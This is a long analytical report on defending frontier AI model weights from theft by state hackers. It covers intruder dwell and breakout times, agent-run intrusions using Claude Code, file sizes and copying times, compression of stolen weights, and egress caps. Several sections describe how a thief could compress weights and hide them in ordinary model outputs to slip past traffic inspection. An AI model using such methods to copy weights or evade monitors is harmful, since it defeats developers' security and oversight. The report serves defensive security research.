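Keeping logs for longer helps only if the intruder can't delete them. Salt Typhoon routinely cleared logs on the devices it used, and in some cases stopped devices from sending logs elsewhere. Kutscher recommends sending records from network devices to central storage and keeping them well beyond 90 days. Cisco Talos advises watching for a drop in the normal number of log entries, which can reveal tampering. Some evidence also outlasts the ordinary logs by accident. Backups preserved BRICKSTORM after the attackers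 had removed it, and Windows servers keep one record of logins for much longer than their usual event logs.

Keeping logs longer mainly improves what a company can learn after an intrusion. It doesn't make the first alert come sooner unless a person or program is reading the logs as they arrive.

### How much data left

F5 disclosed that attackers took "certain files" and portions of source code, but it did not say how much data they took. The government agencies also give only the kinds of data, such as mail, account databases and customer records. Any comparison with the size of a model's weights is therefore rough.

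Source code and mail are mostly text, so a few gigabytes (billions of bytes) would hold a great deal of either, and a thief can choose what to take. A model file of one terabyte, the low end of the range RAND gave in 2024, is as large as 200 compressed code archives, assuming a generous 5 gigabytes for each. A thief also needs nearly the whole weight file, whereas part of a code base can be valuable by itself, particularly with a list of unfixed flaws.

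These cases are weak evidence that a state could send out a whole model unnoticed, because the transfers the victims overlooked may have been hundreds of times smaller. Salt Typhoon is a partial exception, because the group hid its transfers among the traffic of very busy machines, where even a large transfer might not stand out. But nobody has published how much data the group moved.

However, long dwell times let a thief take the weights slowly. A terabyte spread over BRICKSTORM's average stay of 393 days comes to about 2.5 gigabytes a day, or one of those code archives every second day. Over 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, it comes to about 8 gigabytes a day. A company that failed to notice one archive leaving might well miss the next. But the thief has to keep its access to the weights for the whole period, risking discovery each day, and the developer may have replaced the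 model with a better one by the time the last part arrives.

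## How fast intruders spread: CrowdStrike's breakout time figures

An intruder can spread through a network in half an hour and still go unnoticed for months, so a short breakout time is compatible with a long dwell time. Before breakout, a defender can end the intrusion by isolating one machine, but afterwards the defender has to find every machine and account the intruder has reached.

### Which intrusions have a breakout time

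CrowdStrike sells EDR and hunts for intruders for its customers, so it can often see an intruder both arrive on a first machine and move to a second. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) lists the steps in between as exploring the network, gaining wider permissions and stealing credentials.

Breakout time figures exclude intruders who never reach a second machine, such as those the defender expels early and thieves who find what they want on the first. To measure a breakout time, CrowdStrike must detect the intruder on both machines. Many state groups enter through edge devices that can't run EDR, so the software may first record them on an ordinary server, weeks after they got in. A breakout time measured from that point would omit their move from the edge device to the server.

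When defenders expel intruders quickly, the published average breakout time can fall, making attackers seem faster even if they haven't changed. Suppose six intruders would need 10, 20, 40, 60, 120 and 240 minutes to break out, an average of 82 minutes. If their victims expel anyone still on the first machine after 90 minutes, only the four fastest break out, and their average is about 33 minutes.

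CrowdStrike cautioned that breakout time "isn't a universal metric", because intruders move faster through badly defended networks. It expected these differences to average out across the many industries and regions in its data.

### Criminal groups, 2021 to 2025

The yearly averages that CrowdStrike published in February 2026 cover only "eCrime", meaning groups that hack for money.

| Year | Average breakout time, criminal groups |
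|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

CrowdStrike describes the latest change as a 65% increase in speed, which means that breakout time fell by 40%. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds. That leaves a person little time to explore the network, so the intruder had presumably prepared the next step in advance.

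These are averages, so the typical breakout may be much faster. If five breakouts took 1, 5, 10, 20 and 109 minutes, the average would be 29 minutes, and a defender who took 29 minutes to respond would be too late in four of the five.

In one 2025 intrusion, the intruders began taking data out about four minutes after first access. A criminal group persuaded an employee of an American law firm to grant remote access to a workstation. The firm's firewall blocked the group's first attempt to send files out, less than three minutes after first access. The group then switched to a cloud storage service, and CrowdStrike's timeline shows that this transfer ran from just after four minutes to almost 1 hour 26 minutes. CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected the theft before it was complete.

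The group took files only from that workstation and the shared folders it could access, so the intrusion has no breakout time. The defenders had about twenty times as long to act during the transfer as before it.

### The 2018 ranking of state groups

CrowdStrike did once publish breakout times for state groups. CrowdStrike (2019) gave these averages for intrusions in 2018:

| Attackers | Average breakout time in 2018 |
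|---|---|
| Russian state groups | 18 minutes 49 seconds |
| North Korean state groups | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Chinese state groups | 4 hours |
| Iranian state groups | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| Criminal groups | 9 hours 42 minutes |

The company drew on more than 30,000 attempted intrusions, but it averaged only those in which it detected lateral movement and could tell who was responsible. Each country's average may therefore rest on far fewer cases. Speeds also vary widely among groups from the same country. *Russia* (Loeb, 2019), a news article on the ranking, reports that some Chinese groups were considerably faster than four hours.

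No newer public ranking by country appears to exist, and CrowdStrike's averages for 2021 to 2025 exclude state groups. The 2018 figures are a poor guide to current speeds. Criminals were the slowest group that year, and by 2025 their average breakout time was one-twentieth as long. State groups may have sped up as much or hardly at all.

The early figures aren't comparable with the later series either. The average across all attackers was 1 hour 58 minutes in 2017 and 4 hours 37 minutes in 2018. According to Loeb, CrowdStrike suggested that the average rose because slower groups had become more active and more customers had installed software better at stopping intrusions. It also acknowledged that researchers with other data might arrive at different times. Only the early figures include state groups, though articles sometimes present the 1 hour 58 minutes and the later 29 minutes as one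 trend.

### The 22-second hand-off

Mandiant measures a related interval. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may for instance install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

That is a fall by a factor of about 1,300, which mostly reflects less waiting rather than faster hacking. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred software, or a hidden connection for it, during the original break-in, so the second group can start work the first time it contacts the network. The second group still has to explore the network and find what it wants.

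The 22-second figure can't be used to estimate how fast a state would reach a model's weights, because an intelligence service that breaks in itself doesn't need to hand off access to another group. But the figure matters to a defender who finds minor malicious software on a laptop. In 2022, a security team typically had some hours before anyone more dangerous took over, and it can no longer count on having that time.

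### From a second machine to the weights

Breakout time measures how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. The second may be a colleague's laptop with no more access to the weights than the first. Mandiant's red teams needed five to seven days to reach their objectives, and a 29-minute breakout is less than half a percent of that. A thief who broke out instantly would reach the weights only 29 minutes sooner, if the remaining steps took as long as before.

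Breakout time can also make a network look safer than it is. If the first account an intruder takes over belongs to an engineer who can read the weights, the intruder may not need to move to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who tricked employees by telephone, took over their accounts and copied data from the online services those accounts could open. One group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account, with no lateral movement for a defender to detect.

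State groups have reasons to move more slowly than they could. Each move to a new machine creates activity that monitoring can record, and a group that is caught can lose access that may have taken months to get. The intruders at F5 did almost nothing for more than a year. Some espionage groups don't need to go deeper into the network. Kutscher describes groups that collect sensitive data and passwords from the traffic passing through edge devices, without touching the servers and workstations behind them. Model weights are unlikely to pass through such a device in readable form, so a thief would usually have to go further in.

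CrowdStrike treated a short breakout time as a sign of skill when it published its ranking. That is reasonable for attackers in a hurry, but a skilled and patient group would rank low. The Russian average shows that state groups can move within minutes when they want to. A group after model weights might search slowly for the file for weeks, then hurry once it can read it.

### Intrusions run by AI

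In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a hacking campaign. Human operators assigned the tasks. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, at "physically impossible request rates".

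The human share limits how much time such a campaign can save. If 10–20% of the work still goes at human speed and the rest takes no time, the whole operation becomes five to ten times faster. A week-long operation would shrink to between 17 and 34 hours. This assumes that the human share of operations matches the human share of time. Anthropic's estimate doesn't establish that, and the remaining human decisions could easily be the slow ones.

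*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes four more campaigns, which CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026. All four used Claude Code. One attacker compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. When defences on one victim's network blocked the agent's first attempt, it changed tactics 29 seconds later, and after another 17 minutes it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts. CrowdStrike could tell that the attackers were using AI agents because the attackers had left their own software exposed on the internet. A competent intelligence service would be more careful, so its use of AI might not appear in a sample like this.

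Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Columbus that people at a keyboard issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. He said the agents used known weaknesses, only faster. Microsoft similarly concluded in its yearly security report that AI has cut the time for finding credentials, spreading through a network and removing data from days to minutes, without introducing new methods of attack, according to the news item *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026). Amazon recorded an agent completing a full attack on one of its decoy systems in 12 minutes 42 seconds, though decoys are built to attract attackers and may be easier to get through than real networks.

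An agent that issues commands quickly may not progress as quickly, since it may try many useless things that an experienced person would skip. Those attempts also give defenders more to detect. In September 2026, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation, suffered an attack that AI agents ran after the initial break-in. Columbus gives the institute's detection time as 19 minutes, although containing the attack took more than a day. A state group that wanted to stay hidden might have to slow its agents down and so lose some of their advantage.

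Rapid7, another security company, reported in October 2026 that human operators were behind most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology allowed. Kutscher likewise wrote that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI, and that most came from ordinary human and organisational failures. By November, however, CrowdStrike's threat hunters had counted three times as many agent-run intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the first half. Without the underlying counts, it is hard to tell whether agent-run intrusions are a large share of all intrusions or a small but quickly growing one.

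### The interests of the firms that publish speed figures

Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell protection against fast attackers. Alspach (2026), in *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in a speech that "breakout time is over" and that defenders have no time at all. He also introduced a new AI product for defenders in that speech. His claim is too strong even by CrowdStrike's own evidence, since the agent in Argentina needed 17 minutes for one step.

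The commercial interest probably affects which numbers get attention more than it affects their accuracy. In 2019 CrowdStrike published an overall average that had more than doubled in a year, even though slower intruders didn't help its sales message. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that attackers in its fastest cases went from first access to removing data in 72 minutes, as Columbus notes. Across all the attacks in Sophos's sample, the same interval was about 79 hours. A developer has to prepare for the fast cases, even though they don't show how fast a typical intruder will move.

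CrowdStrike's executives have not agreed on a replacement for breakout time. The company has widened its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* to cover automated attacks as well as manual intrusions. If a future speed figure covers both, it won't be comparable with the averages up to 2025.

### Timed tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get through simulated company networks without human help. Its results are relevant to the later steps of a theft, which breakout time does not measure.

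One of AISI's simulations, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. With the same amount of computation, models went from completing an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026. The best single run reached step 22. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and another 8 to finish the last ten steps. The Decoder gives a later estimate of around 20 expert hours for the whole attack, and reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, a result AISI announced in April 2026.

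AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulation, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

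AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions would not perform in the same way. Those safeguards protect a developer only against attackers who depend on the public versions. A state with a comparable model of its own could run it without safeguards. The simulated network also wasn't an AI developer's. On a developer's network, an attacker would still have to find the weights and get past their encryption. But these models went through a defended network from beginning to end in hours, without the human decisions that would have delayed the campaign Anthropic described.

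The formula for the detection deadline shows how much this could matter. Suppose a thief is ready to send out the weights 5 hours 18 minutes after breaking in, and the developer again needs 12 hours to respond. If copying takes 48 hours, an alert can come as late as 41 hours after the break-in. If copying takes 6 hours, the deadline falls 42 minutes before the break-in, so even instant detection would be too late. For the human intruder in the earlier example, the deadline for a 6-hour copy fell on day 27.

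## How long it takes to copy a model's weights

The copying times of 48 hours and 6 hours in the earlier examples were invented. A real copying time depends on the size of the file and how fast the intruder can send it out. Public information about both is good enough for a rough calculation.

### From parameters to file size

Weights are also called parameters, and the developer chooses how many bits to use for storing each one. Since a byte has eight bits, the file size in bytes is

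size = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

The original GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. They would fill 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 0.9 terabytes at 4 bits. Developers round weights to fewer bits so that the model needs fewer processors to run.

Anyone can check the formula against models whose developers have published the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Its documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists a 4-bit format for the weights. The formula predicts 1.4 terabytes, and the programmer Simon Willison found that the download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Some excess is normal because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and developers often keep parts of a model at higher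 precision.

The Chinese model Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion for any one token, according to its developer, Qwen. A thief still needs all 2.4 trillion, because different tokens use different parts of the model. *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, lists the file size at several precisions. The table also includes two DeepSeek models, with sizes from Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026).

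| Published model | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 16-bit version | 2.4 trillion | 4.89 TB | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.8, 8-bit version | 2.4 trillion | 2.50 TB | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.8, 4-bit version | 2.4 trillion | 1.45 TB | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | 1.7 trillion | 0.89 TB | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 0.16 TB | 4.5 |

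Kimi K3 has over 50% more parameters than the original GPT-4 reportedly had, but its file is less than half the size of GPT-4's at 16 bits. So a model can have more parameters without taking longer to steal. A developer may also store the same model at several precisions, and a thief would probably prefer the smallest copy that works well. Mistral Large 4, whose weights were released in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). By the formula, its weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

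### Models with secret weights

A state would have no reason to steal the files in the table, since it can download them. Developers of the most capable closed models seldom publish their sizes. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" in its list of security controls. This is the best public evidence of a closed model's size, because it comes from a developer describing what it protects. The report doesn't specify the model or precision, so the copy that serves customers could be smaller than the one Anthropic's researchers keep.

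Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, told investors that the company's Grok 5 model would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Its weights would take up 3 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 12 terabytes at 16 bits. Musk's statement to investors about an unfinished product is weaker evidence than a security report, but the two are consistent.

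Some leading models have been much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, according to The Decoder. At 8 bits per parameter, their weights would take up about 200 and 400 gigabytes. The next table therefore uses 300 gigabytes for a small frontier model, 1 terabyte for a large one at 4 bits, and 4 terabytes for a large one at higher precision.

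### From file size to copying time

Network engineers measure speed in bits per second and file size in bytes, so the copying time is

*C* = 8 × size / usable rate.

| Usable rate | 300 GB | 1 TB | 4 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 40 minutes | 2.2 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 6.7 hours | 22 hours | 3.7 days |
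| 10 megabits per second | 2.8 days | 9.3 days | 37 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 28 days | 93 days | 370 days |

A transfer can run only as fast as the slowest part of its route, which might be the disk, a firewall or the receiving machine. The times in the table also assume that the transfer never stops. If the intruder can send for only eight hours a day, transfers listed as taking several days will take about three times as long, while those listed at under eight hours need not take any longer.

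Inside a data centre, rates above 10 gigabits per second are realistic. vLLM's developers loaded the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 from shared storage in 545 seconds (about 21 gigabits per second), and in 306 seconds (about 38 gigabits per second) with better settings. Loading divides the file among several processors, so an ordinary copy to one machine may be slower. Still, the file's size probably won't give the model's developer much time to stop an intruder who is moving the weights between internal servers.

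The data rate from the data centre to the internet depends on what the developer sells. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. The text averages only 278 megabits per second in total. If each user also receives one image a day, the average rises to 14 gigabits per second, and half an hour of audio raises it to 281 gigabits per second.

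A thief sending at 1 gigabit per second would therefore more than triple the text service's traffic, but add less than half a percent to that of the service with audio. A developer of a text service thus has a much better chance of noticing the extra traffic. Either connection could probably carry it, since operators build for peaks well above the average.

An intruder who copies at 100 or 10 megabits per second is either copying slowly to avoid attention or restricted by a limit on transfer speed. Anthropic says it limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, but doesn't publish the limit. A steady 10 megabits per second moves 108 gigabytes a day. The slow theft considered earlier, copying one terabyte over the 122-day median for espionage, needs less than 1 megabit per second.

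If the response takes 12 hours, as in the invented example, an alert at the first byte would come too late to stop any of the three files from being fully copied at 1 gigabit per second. At 100 megabits per second, it would come early enough for the two larger files but not for the 300-gigabyte one. These estimates don't apply to an insider who carries the file out on a portable drive.

### Staging and relays

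Intruders often gather data on one machine inside the network before sending it out, which investigators call staging. They may also send it through relays, intermediate machines that hide its final destination. If each transfer has to finish before the next begins, the times add up. Suppose an intruder copies a 1-terabyte file to a staging server at 10 gigabits per second, sends it to a rented relay at 1 gigabit per second, and then downloads it to their own machine at 100 megabits per second. The transfers take 13 minutes, 2.2 hours and 22 hours, or about a day in total.

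Disconnecting the developer's network helps only during the first 3 of the 25 hours, before the complete file is on the relay. After that, only someone able to seize the relay could still stop the theft. A relay lengthens the copying time only if it has to pass the data on as it arrives, because a slow connection further along the route then also slows the transfer out of the network.

Staging the weights on another machine inside the network gives the developer more time, because it happens before any data leaves. It also requires a terabyte or more of free space, and a file that large on a server that shouldn't have it is a good reason to investigate. But an intruder who can send the data straight from the weight store doesn't need to stage it.

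### How far a thief can compress the weights

A thief can also make the file smaller. Ordinary compression for running a model has to leave it usable immediately and at low cost. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept more damage from compression, because further training after the theft can repair some of it. They tested this on two small open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

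| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues' main result is that the smaller model can be compressed 14-fold, which they round up to 16-fold, with a loss of 1.6 points. The repair used only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

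The larger model lost far more, perhaps because it had only a twentieth as much repair training, but the tests don't show how it would have done with more training. Both models are also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. A multiple-choice exam may miss damage that would matter to a thief, for example in long programming tasks where small errors accumulate.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that 100-fold compression may be possible for large models, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They compressed Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per parameter. The compressed weights differed little from the originals on average, but the researchers lacked the computing resources to run the usual tests on the compressed model.

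A small average difference doesn't show that the model still works. The measure is the mean squared difference, which is small whenever the weights themselves are small, as they tend to be in wider models. Even a file of zeros could look accurate. Information theory gives a rough check. Storing independent numbers with a bell-shaped distribution in *R* bits each leaves at least 2^(−2*R*) of the squared error that a file of zeros would have. At 0.1 bits each, that is 87%. Real weights have some structure that compression can use, but a 160-fold reduction would need a great deal of it to keep most of the information.

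Compression also saves less on models that already use few bits per parameter. Storing Kimi K3 at 1.15 bits per parameter would take about 400 gigabytes, a quarter of its published size. It is unknown whether a model trained for 4-bit weights would keep its performance at that level of compression as well as the small 16-bit model did. A 4-terabyte file at 16 bits would shrink to under 300 gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, its copying time would fall from 3.7 days to about 6 hours, half the response time in the invented example.

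Compressing the file also takes time and computing power. If the intruder compresses it on the developer's machines before the transfer, the defender has another activity to detect. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the time and computing power needed for compression.

### A theft hidden in ordinary answers

So far the intruder has simply sent the file out. Brown and colleagues consider a developer that inspects all traffic leaving its model servers and lets through only what looks like normal output. Their intruder already controls such a server and can read the weights, but has to hide the data in answers to accounts it also controls. The theft then takes

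*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*) days.

*M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *N* is the number of accounts, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, and *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume that there are 200,000 accounts, that a tenth of the bits they receive can carry hidden data, and that the model is GPT-4's reported size at 16 bits per parameter, or 28.8 trillion bits in total.

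Ten pages of text come to 240,000 bits. Each account can therefore receive 24,000 hidden bits a day, or 3 kilobytes, and all of them together 600 megabytes. At that rate, 3.6 terabytes take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. The same calculation for the other kinds of output gives these times:

| Daily output per user | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
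| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, one image, 30 minutes of audio and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

An intruder who could send the uncompressed file openly at 1 gigabit per second would need 8 hours. If inspection forced the intruder to hide the data in text, the theft would take 18,000 times as long, or about 560 times as long with 32-fold compression. Inspection makes much less difference for a service that sends out a lot of audio or video, because that traffic can hide a large amount of data.

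### The assumptions behind the hidden theft

Adding one image to the text output shortens the theft by a factor of 51, more than the compression does. This assumes that an intruder on the server with the weights can also put data into the images. Brown and colleagues note that the developer can limit what passes between the model's server and the machine that produces the images if the two are separate and the second receives only text. The text row may then apply even though customers receive images.

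The 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per parameter, which is more compression than any of the exam results cover. At the 14-fold compression that did well on the smaller model, the text-only theft takes 431 days instead of 188, and the theft with images takes 8.5 days instead of 3.7. For a model with as many parameters as Kimi K3, compressed to the same 1.15 bits per parameter, the theft would take 671 days with text only and 13 days with images.

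Brown and colleagues treat 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the service's assumed users, as an upper limit because they expect a larger group to stand out. An intruder with 2,000 accounts would need a hundred times as long, or about a year for the compressed model with images. The hidden share of a tenth is also an upper limit in their table. It comes from research on text, and they apply it to images, audio and video for simplicity, though they think these might carry more.

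Ten pages of text a day may be too low for current use. It is a plausible average for somebody chatting with a model, but a programming agent can produce far more. If the intruder's accounts could receive 100 pages a day without looking unusual, the 188 days would fall to 19. Brown and colleagues also assign a fixed chance of detection to each day, regardless of how much the intruder sends.

The paper tested a watermark for tracing stolen copies and two ways to make the weights harder to steal. Training a small model to resist compression made it 3–10% harder to compress. If the compressed file were larger by the same percentage, the 188-day theft would take 6 to 19 days longer.

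The other defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. This would help most against an attacker who has to collect the pieces over weeks or months. Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily recover a usable version of a single layer, one of the many stages that make up a model. Recovering the whole model proved much harder, so the defence may still have some value, but they didn't find a version that reliably stops the theft.

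## Limiting outbound traffic to lengthen the copying

A developer can set an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. With a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a 1-terabyte file takes at least ten days to get out, even if the intruder has taken over every computer behind the cap. The intruder can shorten that time by compressing the weights, which the developer can't control.

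A cap on outbound traffic slows even a theft that nobody has noticed, because it applies to all data leaving the data centre. Monitoring software has to distinguish stolen data from ordinary traffic, which is hard if the thief disguises it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. But a daily cap only delays the thief. If copying a file takes ten days under the cap, the thief will have all of it unless someone notices the transfer within that time.

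### A model's lifetime output

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt considered a stronger version in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If a model sends out less data over its working life than its weights take up, the developer could cap total uploads below the size of the weights. A thief could then never get a full copy out through the network, however long the intrusion lasted.

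Greenblatt thought this possible because a developer that expected to use far more computing power on running its best model than on training it would do better to train a better model. He expected such a model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. By a common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla scaling, developers get the most from a given amount of training computing power with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Customers also send in most of the tokens a model processes in use, and those don't have to leave the data centre.

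If a model generates 20 tokens per parameter over its lifetime, its output at 2 bytes per token is 80 times the size of its weights at 4 bits per parameter. If the developer could compress the output to 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt considered optimistic, the output would be half the size of the weights.

His own example was a future GPT-6, whose weights he put at 100 terabytes. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, the compressed output would come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the weights. As a check, he extrapolated from OpenAI's output at the time and got about 200 trillion tokens in six months, a quarter of the total for the books.

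Output has grown roughly as he expected, but the weights seem to have grown much less. OpenAI's API processed about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of them were output, that is about 160 trillion output tokens in six months, though this covers all of OpenAI's models. Public evidence suggests that the weights of closed models take up a few terabytes, perhaps 12 for Grok 5 at full precision. Even at 0.1 bits per token, 160 trillion tokens take up 2 terabytes, about as much as the weights of a large model. A lifetime limit therefore seems impractical for a widely used model, though it might suit one that few people use.

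Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to breach the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even if they did not guarantee this. He added that he was not a security expert.

He also wanted the limit enforced by equipment an intruder couldn't reprogram. The outgoing cable would be physically incapable of a high upload rate. Splitters on the fibre would feed several independent counters, some built with hardware from unusual manufacturers in case the usual hardware contained a backdoor. The counters would need no internet connection, because staff could read the totals from a display.

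### Room for the customers' traffic

A cap on outbound traffic can't be lower than the traffic customers pay for. Roy Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. A cap just high enough for that text would then delay a thief by about one day.

Other estimates of the traffic are higher. Brown and colleagues assumed a text service that sends out 3 terabytes a day. Google processed about 1 quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, at 2 bytes each, Google sent out about 7 terabytes a day, or 700 gigabytes from each of ten data centres. Google's monthly total had doubled in two months, and at that pace each of the ten would have sent out about 11 terabytes a day by March 2026. If a data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes a day and the weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes, the delay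 could be from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

Dividing the traffic among ten data centres doesn't lengthen the copying if the intruder controls all ten, because they can take a different tenth of the file from each. The copying time then depends on the sum of the ten caps on outbound traffic.

All these times assume that the thief uses the entire allowance. In that case no customer would get an answer for a day, and the developer would almost certainly notice. Rinberg accepts this objection but replies that one day is the minimum even if an intruder has defeated every other defense, and that the figure is easy to scale. A thief who uses only a tenth of the allowance needs ten days. He adds that a developer can easily check that a cap works, since it might be fewer than 200 lines of code or just a cable with low enough bandwidth.

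A cap on outbound traffic must leave slack because traffic has peaks, and a thief can use that slack without displacing any answers to customers. If customers use 1 terabyte a day and the cap is 1.5 terabytes, the thief can send out half a terabyte a day and copy a 1-terabyte file in two days. The developer can reduce the slack by permitting short bursts while keeping the daily total fixed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. The thief could then use the spare capacity only if someone outside sent requests.

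### Compressing the answers

Text compresses well, so a developer can serve the same customers under a lower cap. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the valuable model and an outer one serves customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the developer could tolerate losing. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions.

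The technique, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂(*p*) bits to encode a token to which the weaker model gave probability *p*. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits. In a small experiment for Greenblatt's proposal, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt used 0.1 bits per token in his GPT-6 example, but he thought that figure was unlikely without further measures, such as training the stronger model to write text that the weaker one predicts easily.

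Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, measured several methods. The table's last column applies each result to Rinberg's estimate of 1 terabyte of text a day and 1 terabyte of weights, assuming a cap on outbound traffic just large enough for the compressed text.

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Minimum copying time |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day |
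| Arithmetic coding with a small open model | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| The same, with the small model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 11 days |
| A brief rewrite, then arithmetic coding | 0.034–0.039 | 26–29 days |
| Ten yes/no answers | 0.0006–0.0037 | 9 months to 4.6 years |

The 5.6 and 11 days are the most dependable results in the table because they rest on real conversations between users and chatbots, and the customer receives exactly the text the model wrote. When software chose the topic from the customer's question alone, as it would have to in practice, the share was 0.10 instead of 0.09. One obstacle is that both data centres must compute identical probabilities, since tiny numerical differences between machines can garble the rest of an answer.

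For the rewrites, a large model solved competition mathematics problems and then restated each solution as briefly as it could. The solutions compressed to 0.073 of their original size without any rewriting, so rewriting gained a factor of about 1.9. The same gain on top of topic adaptation would bring the 11 days to about 21, not 26 to 29. A customer who asked for a proof may accept a shorter one, but it is less clear that a rewrite would do for a long program or a legal document. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test any of the lossy methods on open-ended writing.

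The yes/no method gives by far the longest copying time, but the argument for it is the weakest. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it. The larger Claude Opus answers each question yes or no, using one bit, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because Haiku can also run in the inner data centre and generate the same questions there.

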